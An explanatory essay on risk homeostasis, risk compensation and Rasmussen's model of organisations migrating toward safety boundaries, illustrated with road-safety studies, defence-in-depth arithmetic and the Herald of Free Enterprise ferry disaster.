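# Risk homeostasis and migration toward safety boundaries: why adding safety margin may not reduce accident risk

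## What is a safety margin, and what would it mean to use one up?

Risk homeostasis is the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk near a level they prefer, so a safety measure does not lastingly reduce accidents unless it also changes the level they prefer. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, developed it mainly for road traffic. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a related process in industry that he called migration, in which pressure to save money and effort moves everyday work toward the limit of what is safe. If either account is right, making a car or a chemical plant safer may reduce accidents by less than engineers calculated, or not at all.

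Brakes are the standard example. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs about 52 metres to stop, not counting the distance covered while the driver reacts. With brakes that slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 42. The driver can stay at 90 km/h and keep the extra ten metres as protection, or arrive sooner by driving at about 100 km/h, which brings the stopping distance back to 52 metres. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, expected drivers to use up the gain. They thought drivers watched the ratio between the clear field ahead and the "minimum stopping zone", the shortest distance in which the car can halt. Better brakes shrink the zone, but the driver soon learns its new size and restores the old ratio. Their argument was theoretical and appeared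 in a footnote.

A safety margin is the distance between how a system normally runs and the point where its operators lose control. If the driver above has 70 metres of clear road ahead, the old brakes leave a margin of 18 metres and the new ones leave 28. If the driver then speeds up to 100 km/h, the margin falls back to 18 metres, and the driver has used up the extra 10. In other settings the margin may consist of seconds, spare staff or empty hospital beds.

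Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, called the limit the boundary of acceptable performance. Beyond it, people can no longer do the work safely. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the idea to hospitals in *Going solid* and assumed that the risk of an accident falls as the distance from the boundary grows. They added that nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies, and that only accidents give unambiguous information about its position. A hospital can therefore use up much of its margin without anyone there noticing.

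Behavioural adaptation means any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, for better or worse. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, uses this broad definition but notes that researchers mostly study the harmful changes. Risk compensation is adaptation that uses up some of the measure's benefit. Risk homeostasis is a claim about why people compensate and where they stop. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes compensation from homeostasis because an observer can see people stand closer to someone in a mask but can only hypothesise that they want to restore a preferred level of perceived risk.

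### Likelihood, severity and exposure

Some safety measures make an accident less likely, as better brakes do, and others make it less harmful, as airbags do. The expected harm also depends on exposure, which is the amount of risky activity, such as kilometres driven, hours worked, or tasks that a company hands to an AI system. To calculate expected harm, multiply exposure by the chance of an accident per unit of activity and by the average harm per accident.

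total harm = exposure × accidents per unit of exposure × harm per accident

People can respond to a measure through any of the three terms. A driver who speeds up to 100 km/h because of the new brakes may have no more collisions than before, but the car carries about a quarter more energy, so a collision can do more damage. A driver who feels safer may also travel on icy days when they used to stay home, which adds exposure.

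People may compensate less for protection against harm than for protection against accidents. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Science Serving Society, 1991), a book chapter by traffic researcher Leonard Evans, finds little evidence of an important response to measures that change only the chance of death or injury in a crash. Evans compares this with the prevailing view in criminology that the probability of punishment deters people more than its severity does. He argues that the chance of dying in a crash on any one trip is so small that drivers hardly notice when it is halved, whereas they feel better grip or braking every day. He allows for exceptions. People would surely drive more carefully in a car packed with dynamite set to explode at the slightest impact, because death would then be a real prospect on every trip.

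People's response also depends on whether they notice the safety measure. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage faster driving, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response. Drivers can feel many of the devices that prevent crashes but seldom think about those that make crashes less severe, so it is hard to tell whether they respond to a device because they notice it or because it prevents crashes.

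### What can happen to a 20% improvement

Suppose engineers calculate that a new device will cut accidents by 20%, provided that everyone goes on behaving as before. The offset is the share of this expected benefit that changed behaviour removes:

actual reduction = (1 − offset) × expected reduction

In a town with 100 accidents a year, and with exposure held constant, the possible outcomes are these.

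| What people do | Offset | Change in accidents | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become more careful as well | −25% | 25% fall | 75 |
| Behave as before | 0% | 20% fall | 80 |
| Use up half the benefit | 50% | 10% fall | 90 |
| Use up all of it | 100% | none | 100 |
| Take on more risk than the device removes | 150% | 10% rise | 110 |

The Science Serving Society chapter uses the same equation, with a feedback parameter in place of the offset and the sign reversed. It sorts 24 changes to cars, roads and laws by their apparent offset, and finds road examples, or at least candidates, for every row. Steel beams inside car doors have close to zero offset, because most drivers do not know they are there. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but not fast enough to cancel the extra grip. New traffic signals changed the kinds of crashes at junctions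 but left the total about the same. Behaviour may have added to the benefit in the United States in 1974, when some crash and injury rates fell even on roads that the new 55 mph limit did not affect. Evans treats this only as a possibility, because much else disrupted traffic that year.

One experiment in the chapter measured the use of a margin directly. In 1976 Evans and his colleague Herman asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could set the car to accelerate normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of it. The share of accidents that the drivers would have failed to avoid may differ from this, because risk does not have to fall in proportion to the margin.

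An offset can exceed 100% even when people only want their old level of risk back. One cause is misjudgement. Another is a change in what Rasmussen calls the recovery zone, the range of conditions near the boundary in which people can still correct a mistake. If a redesign widens the margin but narrows this zone, or makes the loss of control more abrupt, people who adapt back to the boundary will find mistakes harder to correct there than at the old one. In Rasmussen's account, the "improvement" may then leave the system less safe.

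An offset is harder to measure than to define, because the calculation needs an expected reduction, which engineers can only estimate. If they expected the device in the town to cut accidents by 20% and it cuts them by 10%, drivers may have used up half the benefit, or the estimate may have been too high. Researchers cannot tell which from accident totals alone. They also need to observe the change in behaviour, as Evans and Herman did, or compare people who have the device with similar people who lack it. For most of his 24 cases, Evans thought the uncertainty was too great to give the parameter a numerical value.

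### Risk per what, and to whom

Whether a safety margin has been used up also depends on whether accidents are counted per kilometre or per person. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 km a year on roads with one accident per 200,000 km, which averages 0.05 accidents a year. Safer roads then reduce the rate to one accident per 250,000 km, a 20% improvement. The driver enjoys the new roads, moves further from work and now covers 12,500 km a year. The driver's average is still 0.05 accidents a year, even though the risk per kilometre is 20% lower.

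Evans (2004), in *Measures to improve traffic safety*, reports that deaths per distance travelled on American roads fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002. Risk per kilometre therefore does not stay constant. But Evans describes Wilde's theory as concerning risk per unit of time, and according to Vrolix it also holds that a country's accident toll depends in the long run on the accident rate its population will tolerate. The fall per kilometre would have to be converted to a rate per unit of time or per person before it could be compared with the theory. Deaths per person, for example, would have stayed level if travel per person had grown about seventeenfold, and we can't determine whether it did from the figure per kilometre.

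Raw counts can also overstate a risk. The Science Serving Society chapter describes a five-year study by Herms in which drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. Most of this almost sixfold difference arose because more people used the painted crosswalks. Relative to the number crossing, drivers hit about twice as many people in the painted ones. This doubling is Evans's clearest example of an offset above 100%, and he attributes it to a sense of security among pedestrians that drivers' behavior did not justify. But the study compared different crosswalks, so differences in who used them could explain part of the doubling.

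The size of the offset also depends on whose risk is counted. Someone who drives faster because the car protects its occupants may still be safer than before, but pedestrians face a faster car with no new protection. The offset could then be small for occupants but large for all road users combined.

### Two lines of research

Road-safety research on this idea began with psychologists such as Gibson and Crooks. R. J. Smeed, an early sceptic whom Evans quotes, accepted in 1949 that drivers would nearly always tend to drive faster on better roads, but saw no reason why the number of accidents should always stay exactly the same. Economists later formalised the idea. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* credits Lave and Weber with proposing it in 1970 and Sam Peltzman with the first rigorous application, in 1975. Peltzman studied the safety features that the US government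 made compulsory in cars in the 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists among them seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels, which soften a crash, and dual braking systems, which help to prevent one. He reasoned that a safer car makes what he called driving intensity (speed, thrills, recklessness) less risky, so a rational driver will choose more of it. His theory did not specify how much more, but he concluded from his data that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) disputed the finding. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefit appeared to far outweigh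 it.

Wilde went further than Peltzman on the point that Peltzman's theory had left open. By 1982 he was arguing that people compare the risk they perceive with a target level of risk, the level at which they expect the greatest net benefit, and act to close any gap. On this view, compensation is virtually complete over the long run. Evans thought the claim so plainly false that he likened the attention it received to a debate on whether the earth is flat. The weaker idea, that people compensate to some degree, has met less resistance. In 1987 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich industrial countries, set an expert group to work on the subject, which produced *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System*.

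The industrial line of research began at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. According to Rasmussen, his group started with control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. Accident records then led them to study the operators, the people who planned the operators' work, managers, and eventually law and regulation. They often found that people adapted to a local safety improvement in unforeseen ways that compensated for it. Rasmussen came to attribute disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl to a steady movement toward accident under pressure to cut costs, rather than to a coincidence of separate errors. He wrote that adaptation would "very likely" compensate for a wider margin, and pointed to anti-lock brakes and to Wilde's theory. But his mechanism differs from Wilde's. People move toward the boundary because the cheaper and easier ways of working lie nearer to it, even if nobody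 at the plant wants a certain level of risk.

Both lines contain a modest claim and a drastic one, and arguments about them often shift between the two. The weakest claim is that behaviour adapts to safety measures. A stronger one is that this adaptation removes part of the benefit, and the strongest is that it removes all of it. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described the general suspicion that we "use up" added safety through riskier actions. How much people and organisations use up, and under what conditions, has to be judged on evidence from roads, medicine and industry. The question now also concerns companies that deploy AI systems, since they can use up a gain in reliability by giving the systems harder tasks, checking their work less or releasing them sooner.

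## Do people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a chosen level?

Wilde thought people regulate risk much as a thermostat regulates temperature, with their target level of risk as the setting. The heating runs until the house reaches the chosen temperature. An open window cools the house for a while, but the average over a week stays near the setting. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), Wilde concluded that a population's accident rate is "ultimately dependent on one factor only", namely that target level of risk. He expanded the theory in a book, *Target Risk*, and summarised it in the International Labour Organization Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), a text from the 1990s.

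The summary opens with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as present ones but otherwise identical. Smokers who hold back only for their health would smoke twice as many, so each would run the same risk as before. Fewer people would quit and more would start, so total deaths from smoking would rise. But Wilde argues that people accept only a certain amount of danger in return for their pleasures, so they would cut back on other unhealthy habits and total deaths from lifestyle would stay about the same.

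### How the loop works

A driver on a wet road forms an impression of how likely an accident is and compares it with the risk they are willing to accept. If the road feels more dangerous than that, the driver slows down, leaves a longer gap or concentrates harder. If it feels safer, the driver speeds up, overtakes or pays less attention. How well the adjustment works depends on the driver's judgement and skill. Every choice carries some chance of an accident, and the choices of all road users over a year produce an accident rate. Road users gradually become aware of this rate, which changes their impression of the danger, and they adjust their driving again.

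Wilde meant the loop to cover slow decisions as well as quick ones. Haga (2018), in *リスクホメオスタシス説* (The risk homeostasis theory), gives the examples of servicing a car and wearing a seat belt, which the theory predicts people will do more often when they think the roads are dangerous. Haga also stresses that the loop runs in both directions. Most theories of driving predict that frightened drivers will slow down, but Wilde's also requires drivers to choose riskier behaviour whenever the danger they perceive falls below their target.

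Because people learn about the accident rate only after a delay, a safety measure can appear to work at first. In the earlier example, a town has 100 accidents a year, and a device would cut them by 20% if nobody changed their behaviour. If drivers do not notice the device, accidents fall to 80. Once people realise that the roads are safer, they take more risks and accidents return to 100. If drivers instead believe that the device cuts accidents by 30%, their driving becomes about 43% riskier (1 ÷ 0.7), and accidents rise to about 114 until experience corrects their belief. Wilde expected both errors to be temporary. He cited Sweden and Iceland, where serious accidents fell after the switch to driving on the right and then returned to their earlier trend.

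Wilde allowed one exception, for people who consistently misjudge risk. People who always perceive half the true danger will settle at twice their target risk, just as a thermostat whose thermometer always reads two degrees too high will keep a house two degrees too cold. The accident rate therefore depends on the accuracy of perception as well as the target, and a warning that corrected the misjudgement could permanently reduce accidents without changing the target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why We Worry About Shark Attacks, Not Car Crashes* describes work by Samuel Charlton and colleagues in New Zealand, who concluded that drivers adjust to the risk they perceive but often perceive it wrongly.

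### What sets the target

Wilde derived a person's target level of risk from four kinds of expected cost and benefit, so the target need not reflect a taste for danger. The examples here are from driving.

| What people weigh | Example | Effect on the target if it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of risky behaviour | A courier earns more by driving fast | Raises it |
| Costs of risky behaviour | A speeding fine or a repair bill | Lowers it |
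| Benefits of safe behaviour | An insurance discount for a year without claims | Lowers it |
| Costs of safe behaviour | Arriving late, or an uncomfortable seat belt | Raises it |

The balance varies between people and cultures, and from moment to moment for the same person. Someone late for a flight may accept more risk on the way to the airport than on the way home. Wilde thought that lasting improvements in safety had to come from changes in these four factors, and he preferred rewards for accident-free work to punishment.

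In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde presents evidence that economic ups and downs influenced road deaths per head of population in seven countries. He interprets this as a change in the level of risk people aim for. When unemployment is high, for example, an hour saved by hurrying may earn less, so people have less reason to accept the risk. But people may also drive less in a recession, which would reduce deaths even if they had no target level of risk. Wilde counts the amount of driving among the things people adjust, so this would fit his theory too, but the pattern doesn't favour his theory over simpler explanations.

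### From one driver to a whole population

Wilde applied the same loop to everyone who uses the roads of a country or province, including pedestrians and cyclists. He called the target risk of this whole population the "unique controlling variable". In his theory, accident risk averaged over time does not depend on the design of cars and roads or on drivers' skill. Engineering gives people the opportunity to be safe and training gives them the ability, but he thought people use both to gain speed, mobility or output unless they also want to be safer.

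He made this claim about two measures, accidents per hour of activity and accidents per person per year. Both can stay constant only if people spend the same number of hours on the road each year, so a population could fit one version of the theory but not the other.

Wilde considered deaths per head more relevant than deaths per kilometre. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a 1998 rebuttal from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, O'Neill and Williams quote his claim that American road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. They answer that deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% afterwards, about 39% in all. Both claims can be true, because a rate that rises for several decades and then falls can end close to where it began. But a fall of 39% over some thirty years is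 hard to dismiss as a temporary disturbance. To reconcile it with the theory, Wilde would have to argue that Americans' target level of risk had also fallen, or that they had come to perceive danger more accurately.

### What would refute the theory?

Two predictions follow from Wilde's account. First, if engineers make cars or roads safer while the four costs and benefits stay the same, accidents should return to their former level. Wilde cited German taxis with anti-lock brakes, which had no fewer accidents than taxis without them. Second, changes that employers or governments make to the costs and benefits should have a lasting effect on accidents, even if the cars and roads stay the same. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor point out in *Risk homeostasis theory* that field studies of drivers before and after a safety measure can address only the first prediction.

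A lasting fall in accidents after a purely technical improvement would count against the theory. To treat it as a refutation, however, researchers would have to show that people's target level of risk had not fallen at the same time, that people had judged the improvement correctly, and that they had not taken more risks elsewhere.

Adams (1988), in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, thought that researchers often underestimated risk compensation. But he called Wilde's theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure a target level of risk and no single index covers all the losses that accidents cause. Such an index would have to extend beyond the activity being studied. In the example of the imaginary cigarette, Wilde expects smokers to compensate by giving up other unhealthy habits, so deaths from smoking alone cannot test his theory. Similarly, people whose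 cars become safer might take their extra risk on a ladder, and a researcher who looked only at road deaths would see a real improvement but miss the compensation.

Adams also considered accident statistics worthless as a measure of danger, if danger means the potential to cause harm. If parents keep their children away from a road because the traffic is terrifying, few children are hurt on it, and the statistics make it look safe.

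Wilde's work on the economy suggests a partial solution to the measurement problem. Researchers who cannot observe the target level of risk can still predict it from its causes, for example by forecasting that accidents per head will fall when unemployment rises. This tests the theory only if they decide beforehand which causes matter and how strongly. If they look for a cause only after accidents have fallen, they will usually find one. O'Neill and Williams make this complaint by quoting Evans, who accused the theory's supporters of inventing "ad hoc explanations for every piece of contrary evidence".

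The theory also leaves open how people compensate. Hoyes and Glendon observed in 1993, in a passage Johnson quotes in *GEMS*, that it concerns accident losses and not the behaviour that leads to them. If drivers with better brakes do not speed up, a supporter can suggest that they pay less attention instead. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor list three ways people can compensate in Wilde's model: they can change how they drive, switch to another form of transport, or stay at home. Most experiments only allow people to change how they drive.

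In their own experiment, 70 people each drove a simulator under two conditions. In one, the cars ahead travelled at 20 to 30 mph. In the other, they travelled at 30 to 40 mph while oncoming traffic kept the same speed, so overtaking took longer and left less room for error. In the harder condition, drivers made fewer risky overtakes (those begun with an oncoming car in view) and hit other vehicles less often. Hoyes and colleagues took this as support for the theory, since drivers had more than made up for the added danger within about ten minutes.

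The result has other explanations. Drivers have less reason to overtake a car that is already going faster, so there may have been fewer risky overtakes even if nobody was responding to risk. Hoyes and colleagues replied that two people in a pilot run had judged the harder condition more hazardous, but this does not rule out the explanation. Participants also drove faster and closer to the car in front in the harder condition, the opposite of what compensation would require. Their collision rate overshot its former level, whereas a thermostat-like response would have returned it to that level. Wilde allows for adjustments that are at first too large or too small, and Hoyes and colleagues conceded that they could have reconciled any short-term finding with the theory.

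### Can people sense such small risks?

O'Neill and Williams find no plausible feedback mechanism in Wilde's theory. A thermostat signals a furnace, but they see nothing that could tell individual drivers to take a little more or less risk so that the national accident rate stays constant. They ask whether motorists studied the accident statistics each year. This objection is partly unfair, because if every driver kept their own risk steady, the national rate would stay roughly steady without anyone reading the statistics. But each driver would then have to sense a very small risk accurately.

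The Association for Psychological Science puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at 1 in 84. For someone who makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime, that averages about 1 in 3.4 million per trip, which supports Evans's point that drivers hardly notice when that risk is halved. *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) used similar reasoning to explain why few motorists wore seat belts, even though most knew that belts worked. It argued that people seldom protect themselves voluntarily against very unlikely events, and that the danger of any one trip may be too small to worry a motorist. Thinking about a lifetime of driving might persuade more people to wear seat belts.

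In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless (2002) debate whether drivers can judge risk well enough to keep it at a target level. The case against Wilde is that drivers experience crashes too rarely to use them as a guide, and that the popularity of lotteries and casinos shows how poorly the public understands probability. If this is right, drivers cannot compare the risk of a trip with a target as precisely as Wilde's feedback loop seems to require.

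Wilde replies by comparing people to a thermostat. An insensitive thermometer makes the temperature of a house swing more widely, but he argues that it does not change the average. Likewise, people might be slow to notice that roads have become safer but still respond once they have heard of fewer accidents. This argument holds only if the change eventually becomes large enough for them to notice. If a thermostat does not respond to differences of less than five degrees, the temperature can settle anywhere within five degrees of the setting, and the average need not return to the setting.

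Drivers could also judge risk by skids and near misses, which happen far more often than crashes. This would make the feedback more plausible, but drivers would then be keeping near misses constant rather than deaths. It would also explain why Evans found little response to devices that matter only in a crash. O'Neill and Williams expect the same pattern, accepting that better brakes, headlights and handling may lead people to drive faster, though not by exactly the amount that would restore the old injury rate. They add that even a driver who knows about an airbag still has a new car to protect. The airbag makes a crash less dangerous but doesn't reduce repair costs, so the driver has good reason not to crash as often as full compensation would require.

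### Drivers who feel no risk

The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed in the 1970s that drivers normally feel no risk. Koornstra (1991), in *System theory and individual risk*, a paper from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes their zero-risk model as a monitor that becomes active only when perceived risk passes a threshold. The driver then acts to bring the risk back down. Below the threshold, the driver feels no risk to compare with a target, and so has no reason to seek more.

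Like Rasmussen's account of industry, the zero-risk model can explain risk compensation without a preferred level of risk. Some people who want to save time or enjoy speed will keep going faster until they feel uneasy. Better tyres let these drivers reach a higher speed before they feel uneasy, so they may use up much of the extra grip. Other drivers stay slower because of traffic, the speed limit or their own preference, and they keep the extra grip as added protection. How much of the safety gain is lost depends on how many drivers of each kind there are. In Wilde's loop, by contrast, all drivers have a reason to take more risk as soon as they notice that they are safer.

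### Drivers who keep their arousal steady

D. H. Taylor (not the Taylor of the simulator study) suggested in the 1960s that drivers keep their arousal constant, not their risk. Arousal means bodily and mental alertness or tension. Taylor had recorded small changes in the electrical conductance of drivers' skin, a common sign of arousal, and found that they occurred at a roughly constant rate over time on quite different roads.

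Risk and arousal usually rise together, so the two theories often lead to the same prediction. Their predictions differ when only risk or only arousal changes. A quieter, smoother car is less stimulating to drive but no safer. A driver who wants a certain level of arousal will speed up in it and have more accidents, while one who tracks danger accurately will not. An airbag lowers the risk of death without making the drive less stimulating, so a driver who regulates arousal has no reason to respond to it.

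Researchers disagree about how central arousal is to Wilde's own theory. Koornstra treats the pursuit of stimulation as its core, together with the time people save by driving faster. Hoyes and colleagues see it as a theory about costs and benefits, in which people do not take risks for the sake of risk itself. Wilde's ILO summary supports the second reading, since it defines the target level of risk by the expected gains and losses from travel.

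Koornstra tried to combine the rival accounts. He assumed that danger attracts drivers because it is stimulating and repels them because it is frightening, and that the two effects add up. When the effects are about equally strong, they cancel out across a range of risk levels, within which people are indifferent to risk and make no immediate adjustment. Above this range they become more careful, and below it they look for more stimulation. If fear has no influence, the range shrinks to a single point, which is Wilde's target level. If the range extends down to zero risk, the theory is equivalent to Näätänen and Summala's model. The assumption that the two effects add up comes from general research on motivation and choice, so the combined theory needs to be tested on the road.

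Koornstra's theory also conflicts with Wilde's over what can change the level of risk that people accept. In Wilde's theory, this target level is set outside the feedback loop, and safer cars and roads don't change it. Koornstra argued that people get used to the risks they live with. When a safety measure permanently reduces the danger they experience, their range of indifference gradually moves down too, and a level of risk that once seemed normal begins to feel too high. He therefore expected successive safety measures to reduce casualty rates slowly and with a delay, even if drivers offset part of each measure's benefit.

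## Why do organisations under pressure move toward the edge of safe operation?

Rasmussen started from the work, whereas the theories of driving that compete with Wilde's start from something a driver feels, such as fear or arousal. People can nearly always meet the requirements of a job in several ways. A ferry crew has to load the cars, close the doors and sail, but it can do this with more or fewer people, in a different order, and with or without a second check. Written instructions never settle all of these choices. Rasmussen argued that people settle them by trying small variations, guided largely by cost and effort, and that this gradually brings them closer to the limit of safe operation.

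### A space with three boundaries

Rasmussen's central diagram maps all the ways people could do a job, within three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the company can afford. Beyond that of unacceptable workload, it demands more than people can or will do. Beyond that of acceptable performance, they can lose control and have an accident.

Two gradients act on the people in an organisation. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. According to Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries*, a blog post about the diagram, these gradients partly oppose each other, since managers can raise output by giving people more to do. But a shortcut can suit both managers and workers. Dropping a ten-minute check, for example, saves the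 company time and gives the crew less work. Neither gradient pushes the work back from the boundary of acceptable performance, so the work tends to move toward that boundary.

People also change their methods to cope with day-to-day problems, such as a late lorry or a sick colleague. Rasmussen compared these changes to Brownian movement, the random motion of molecules in a gas. The changes have no overall direction on their own, but they gain one when people repeat those that save time or effort slightly more often than the others.

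Suppose a crew spends 30 minutes on checks before a departure, and at each later departure spends half a minute more or less than the time before. If increases and cuts are equally likely, the expected time stays at 30 minutes. If the crew instead shortens the checks 55% of the time, then after 200 departures it will have made about 110 cuts and 90 increases, and the checks will take about 20 minutes, a third less than at the start.

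Safety campaigns can supply a counter-gradient, a steady pressure away from the boundary. In this example, a campaign that made longer and shorter checks equally likely again would stop the decline but not restore the lost ten minutes, and the decline would resume once the campaign ended. Rasmussen likewise thought the struggle for a good safety culture never ends, because a campaign works only while it opposes the pressures of the work.

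People act on where they think the boundary lies, which may differ from where it is. Rasmussen's diagram therefore shows the perceived boundary as a separate line, and he called the gap between it and the real boundary the error margin. If a campaign leads workers to place the perceived boundary well inside the real one, they can overstep it slightly without harm. But each harmless overstep may persuade them that the perceived boundary was too cautious.

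Only one of Rasmussen's three boundaries is a safety limit. The safety researcher David Woods instead describes a competence envelope, similar to the range of speeds and altitudes within which an aircraft can fly, and leaving it on any side can cause an accident. According to Surfing Complexity, Woods also thinks that pressure to work faster and more cheaply makes a system brittle, so that it performs badly near its limits. The same pressure could also push the system toward those limits. For example, a hospital that cuts staff may run closer to its limit and have fewer people to call on when it gets there.

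The diagram has no scale, so it shows the direction of movement but not the speed. A plant that has run for twenty years without an accident may be far from the boundary or just short of it, and the model fits either case. To test the model, researchers would have to record how people did the work over several years and see whether the changes mostly reduced protection. Rasmussen based his claim that migration causes disasters on court reports, which cover only organisations that have had an accident and leave out companies that faced the same pressure and resisted it.

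### Why nobody has to be reckless

Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike simply by following them exactly. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several to do at once and too little time. Even in nuclear power stations, researchers repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, and these violations looked quite rational given the workload and the time available. An accident investigator can therefore easily find a broken rule, even if everyone had been breaking it for years. Rasmussen was not surprised that accident reviews often named human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases.

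People doing familiar work also rarely analyse the situation afresh each time. They choose between a few actions they know, using only the information they need to tell which one fits. A crew that has sailed safely a hundred times after a quick glance at the car deck has little to prompt it to ask how much safer a longer look would be.

A small example from a distribution warehouse suggests that experience can lead people to check their work less. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) examined eight months of customer complaints about wrong, missing or miscounted goods. Among about twenty goods handlers, those with more years in the job made more mistakes on average. Rasmussen and Svedung argue that experts take less care, to save time and effort, when they expect to notice and correct their mistakes. In this warehouse they often could not notice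 them because the goods had already left. The evidence is weak because it gives mistakes per worker, not per order, and the experienced workers may have handled more orders.

Managers face similar choices. Rasmussen thought that commercial success in a competitive market meant working at the fringes of accepted practice, which can give a company an advantage over its competitors. Competition also leads managers to focus on short-term finances and survival at the expense of long-term safety. Rasmussen and Svedung describe the people who prepare the way for an accident as experts doing their best under local conditions. Their decisions are usually sound by the standards of their own department, but they do not see how these decisions combine with other people's.

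### How defence in depth decays

Designers of hazardous plants try to allow for mistakes by building in several independent barriers, so that no single failure causes an accident. This is called defence in depth. They estimate the protection by multiplying together each barrier's chance of failing. Suppose a dangerous disturbance occurs ten times a year, and each of three barriers fails to stop one disturbance in 100. All three fail together in one disturbance in a million, or once in 100,000 years. The table shows what happens if workers stop maintaining some of the barriers.

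| Barriers still working | Average time between accidents | Chance of a year without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 years | 99.999% |
| 2 | 1,000 years | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 years | about 90% |

A plant that has lost two of its three barriers is ten thousand times as dangerous, but it will probably go the year without an accident. The company saves money on maintenance immediately, while the loss of protection has no visible effect. Rasmussen concluded that defences are likely to degenerate systematically wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

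Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Even if engineers designed them to, a single budget cut can affect the people who maintain all of them. Designers also assume that staff will keep measuring each barrier's reliability once the plant is running. If staff stop, the plant no longer meets the conditions on which the designers based their safety calculations. Rasmussen thought that most of the recent major accidents in large industrial systems had happened after companies under competitive pressure went outside such conditions.

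Defence in depth also makes each person's safe limit depend on what other people do. A maintenance worker can postpone testing a valve without much danger if the backup valve works. The delay is much more dangerous if a colleague in another department has postponed testing the backup because they are counting on the first valve. The first worker's margin has then shrunk, even though they have done nothing new and may never hear of the colleague's decision.

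### How the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized

Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover on 6 March 1987 in good weather, with its bow doors open. It capsized four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall, and 193 people died, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British government summary. Rasmussen and Svedung used the official inquiry's report to trace the decisions that led to the disaster.

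The docking arrangements had reduced the safety margin before anyone forgot to close a door. The shipyard had built the ferry for the route between Dover and Calais, where both ports could load its two car decks at once. The berth at Zeebrugge had only one level. At high tide its ramp could not reach the upper deck unless the crew lowered the bow by filling ballast tanks, which they started to do two hours before arrival. The high-capacity pumps did not serve the forward tanks. A chief engineer complained that pumping took about half the normal crossing time and asked for stronger pumps, but a director seemed to think he was grossly exaggerating. When the ferry left that evening, its bow lay about 0.8 metres deeper than its stern.

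Modifications had also made the ferry about 250 tons heavier than its builders had estimated, and freight vehicles were overloaded by about 13% on average. Officers did not regularly read the draught (the depth of the ship in the water) and entered fictitious figures in the log. Staff on shore counted tickets and heads unreliably, and captains had complained of sailing with 40 to 250 passengers too many as a result. One captain warned that the total was far beyond the ship's life-saving capacity. The inquiry concluded that the director responsible had made no proper effort to solve the problem.

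The timetable left little time for checks. Tight schedules at Dover often made the ferries late into Zeebrugge, and a company memorandum told crews to leave 15 minutes early. On the evening of the disaster the ferry was five minutes late. The company had also assigned fewer officers to this route than to the Calais route, because the longer crossing gave them more time to rest. This met the regulations, but the company did not reorganise the officers' duties to suit the reduced staffing. Crews changed so often that 30 deck officers served on the ferry in little more than three months.

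One man was responsible for closing the bow doors. He had opened them on arrival, supervised maintenance and cleaning, and then fallen asleep in his quarters, where he slept through the call to stations. Others could have prevented the accident, but each acted in a way that was safe only if someone else had done their part.

| Person | What they did | What would have made it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Bosun, a senior deckhand | Left the car deck last, with the doors still open | The man responsible for the doors was on his way |
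| Chief officer | Went to the bridge without seeing the doors close | Someone was at the controls and closed them |
| Captain | Took the absence of a report to mean that the ship was ready | Officers reported every open door |
| Captain | Accelerated to 18 knots | The doors were closed |

The chief officer's conduct shows how a rule can change in practice. A general instruction required the officer in charge of loading to make sure the doors were secure. Officers had come to interpret this as making sure somebody was at the controls. Watching the doors close would have taken about three minutes, but the company wanted the ferry to leave as soon as loading finished, so officers normally went straight to the bridge.

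Tests on models and on a sister ship showed that at 18 knots the bow wave rose two metres above the lip that normally kept water out. Water poured onto the car deck and ran to one side, which tilted the ferry by perhaps 30 degrees, and it capsized. The captains testified that they kept their speed down when the bow was low, but the captain did not do so on this occasion.

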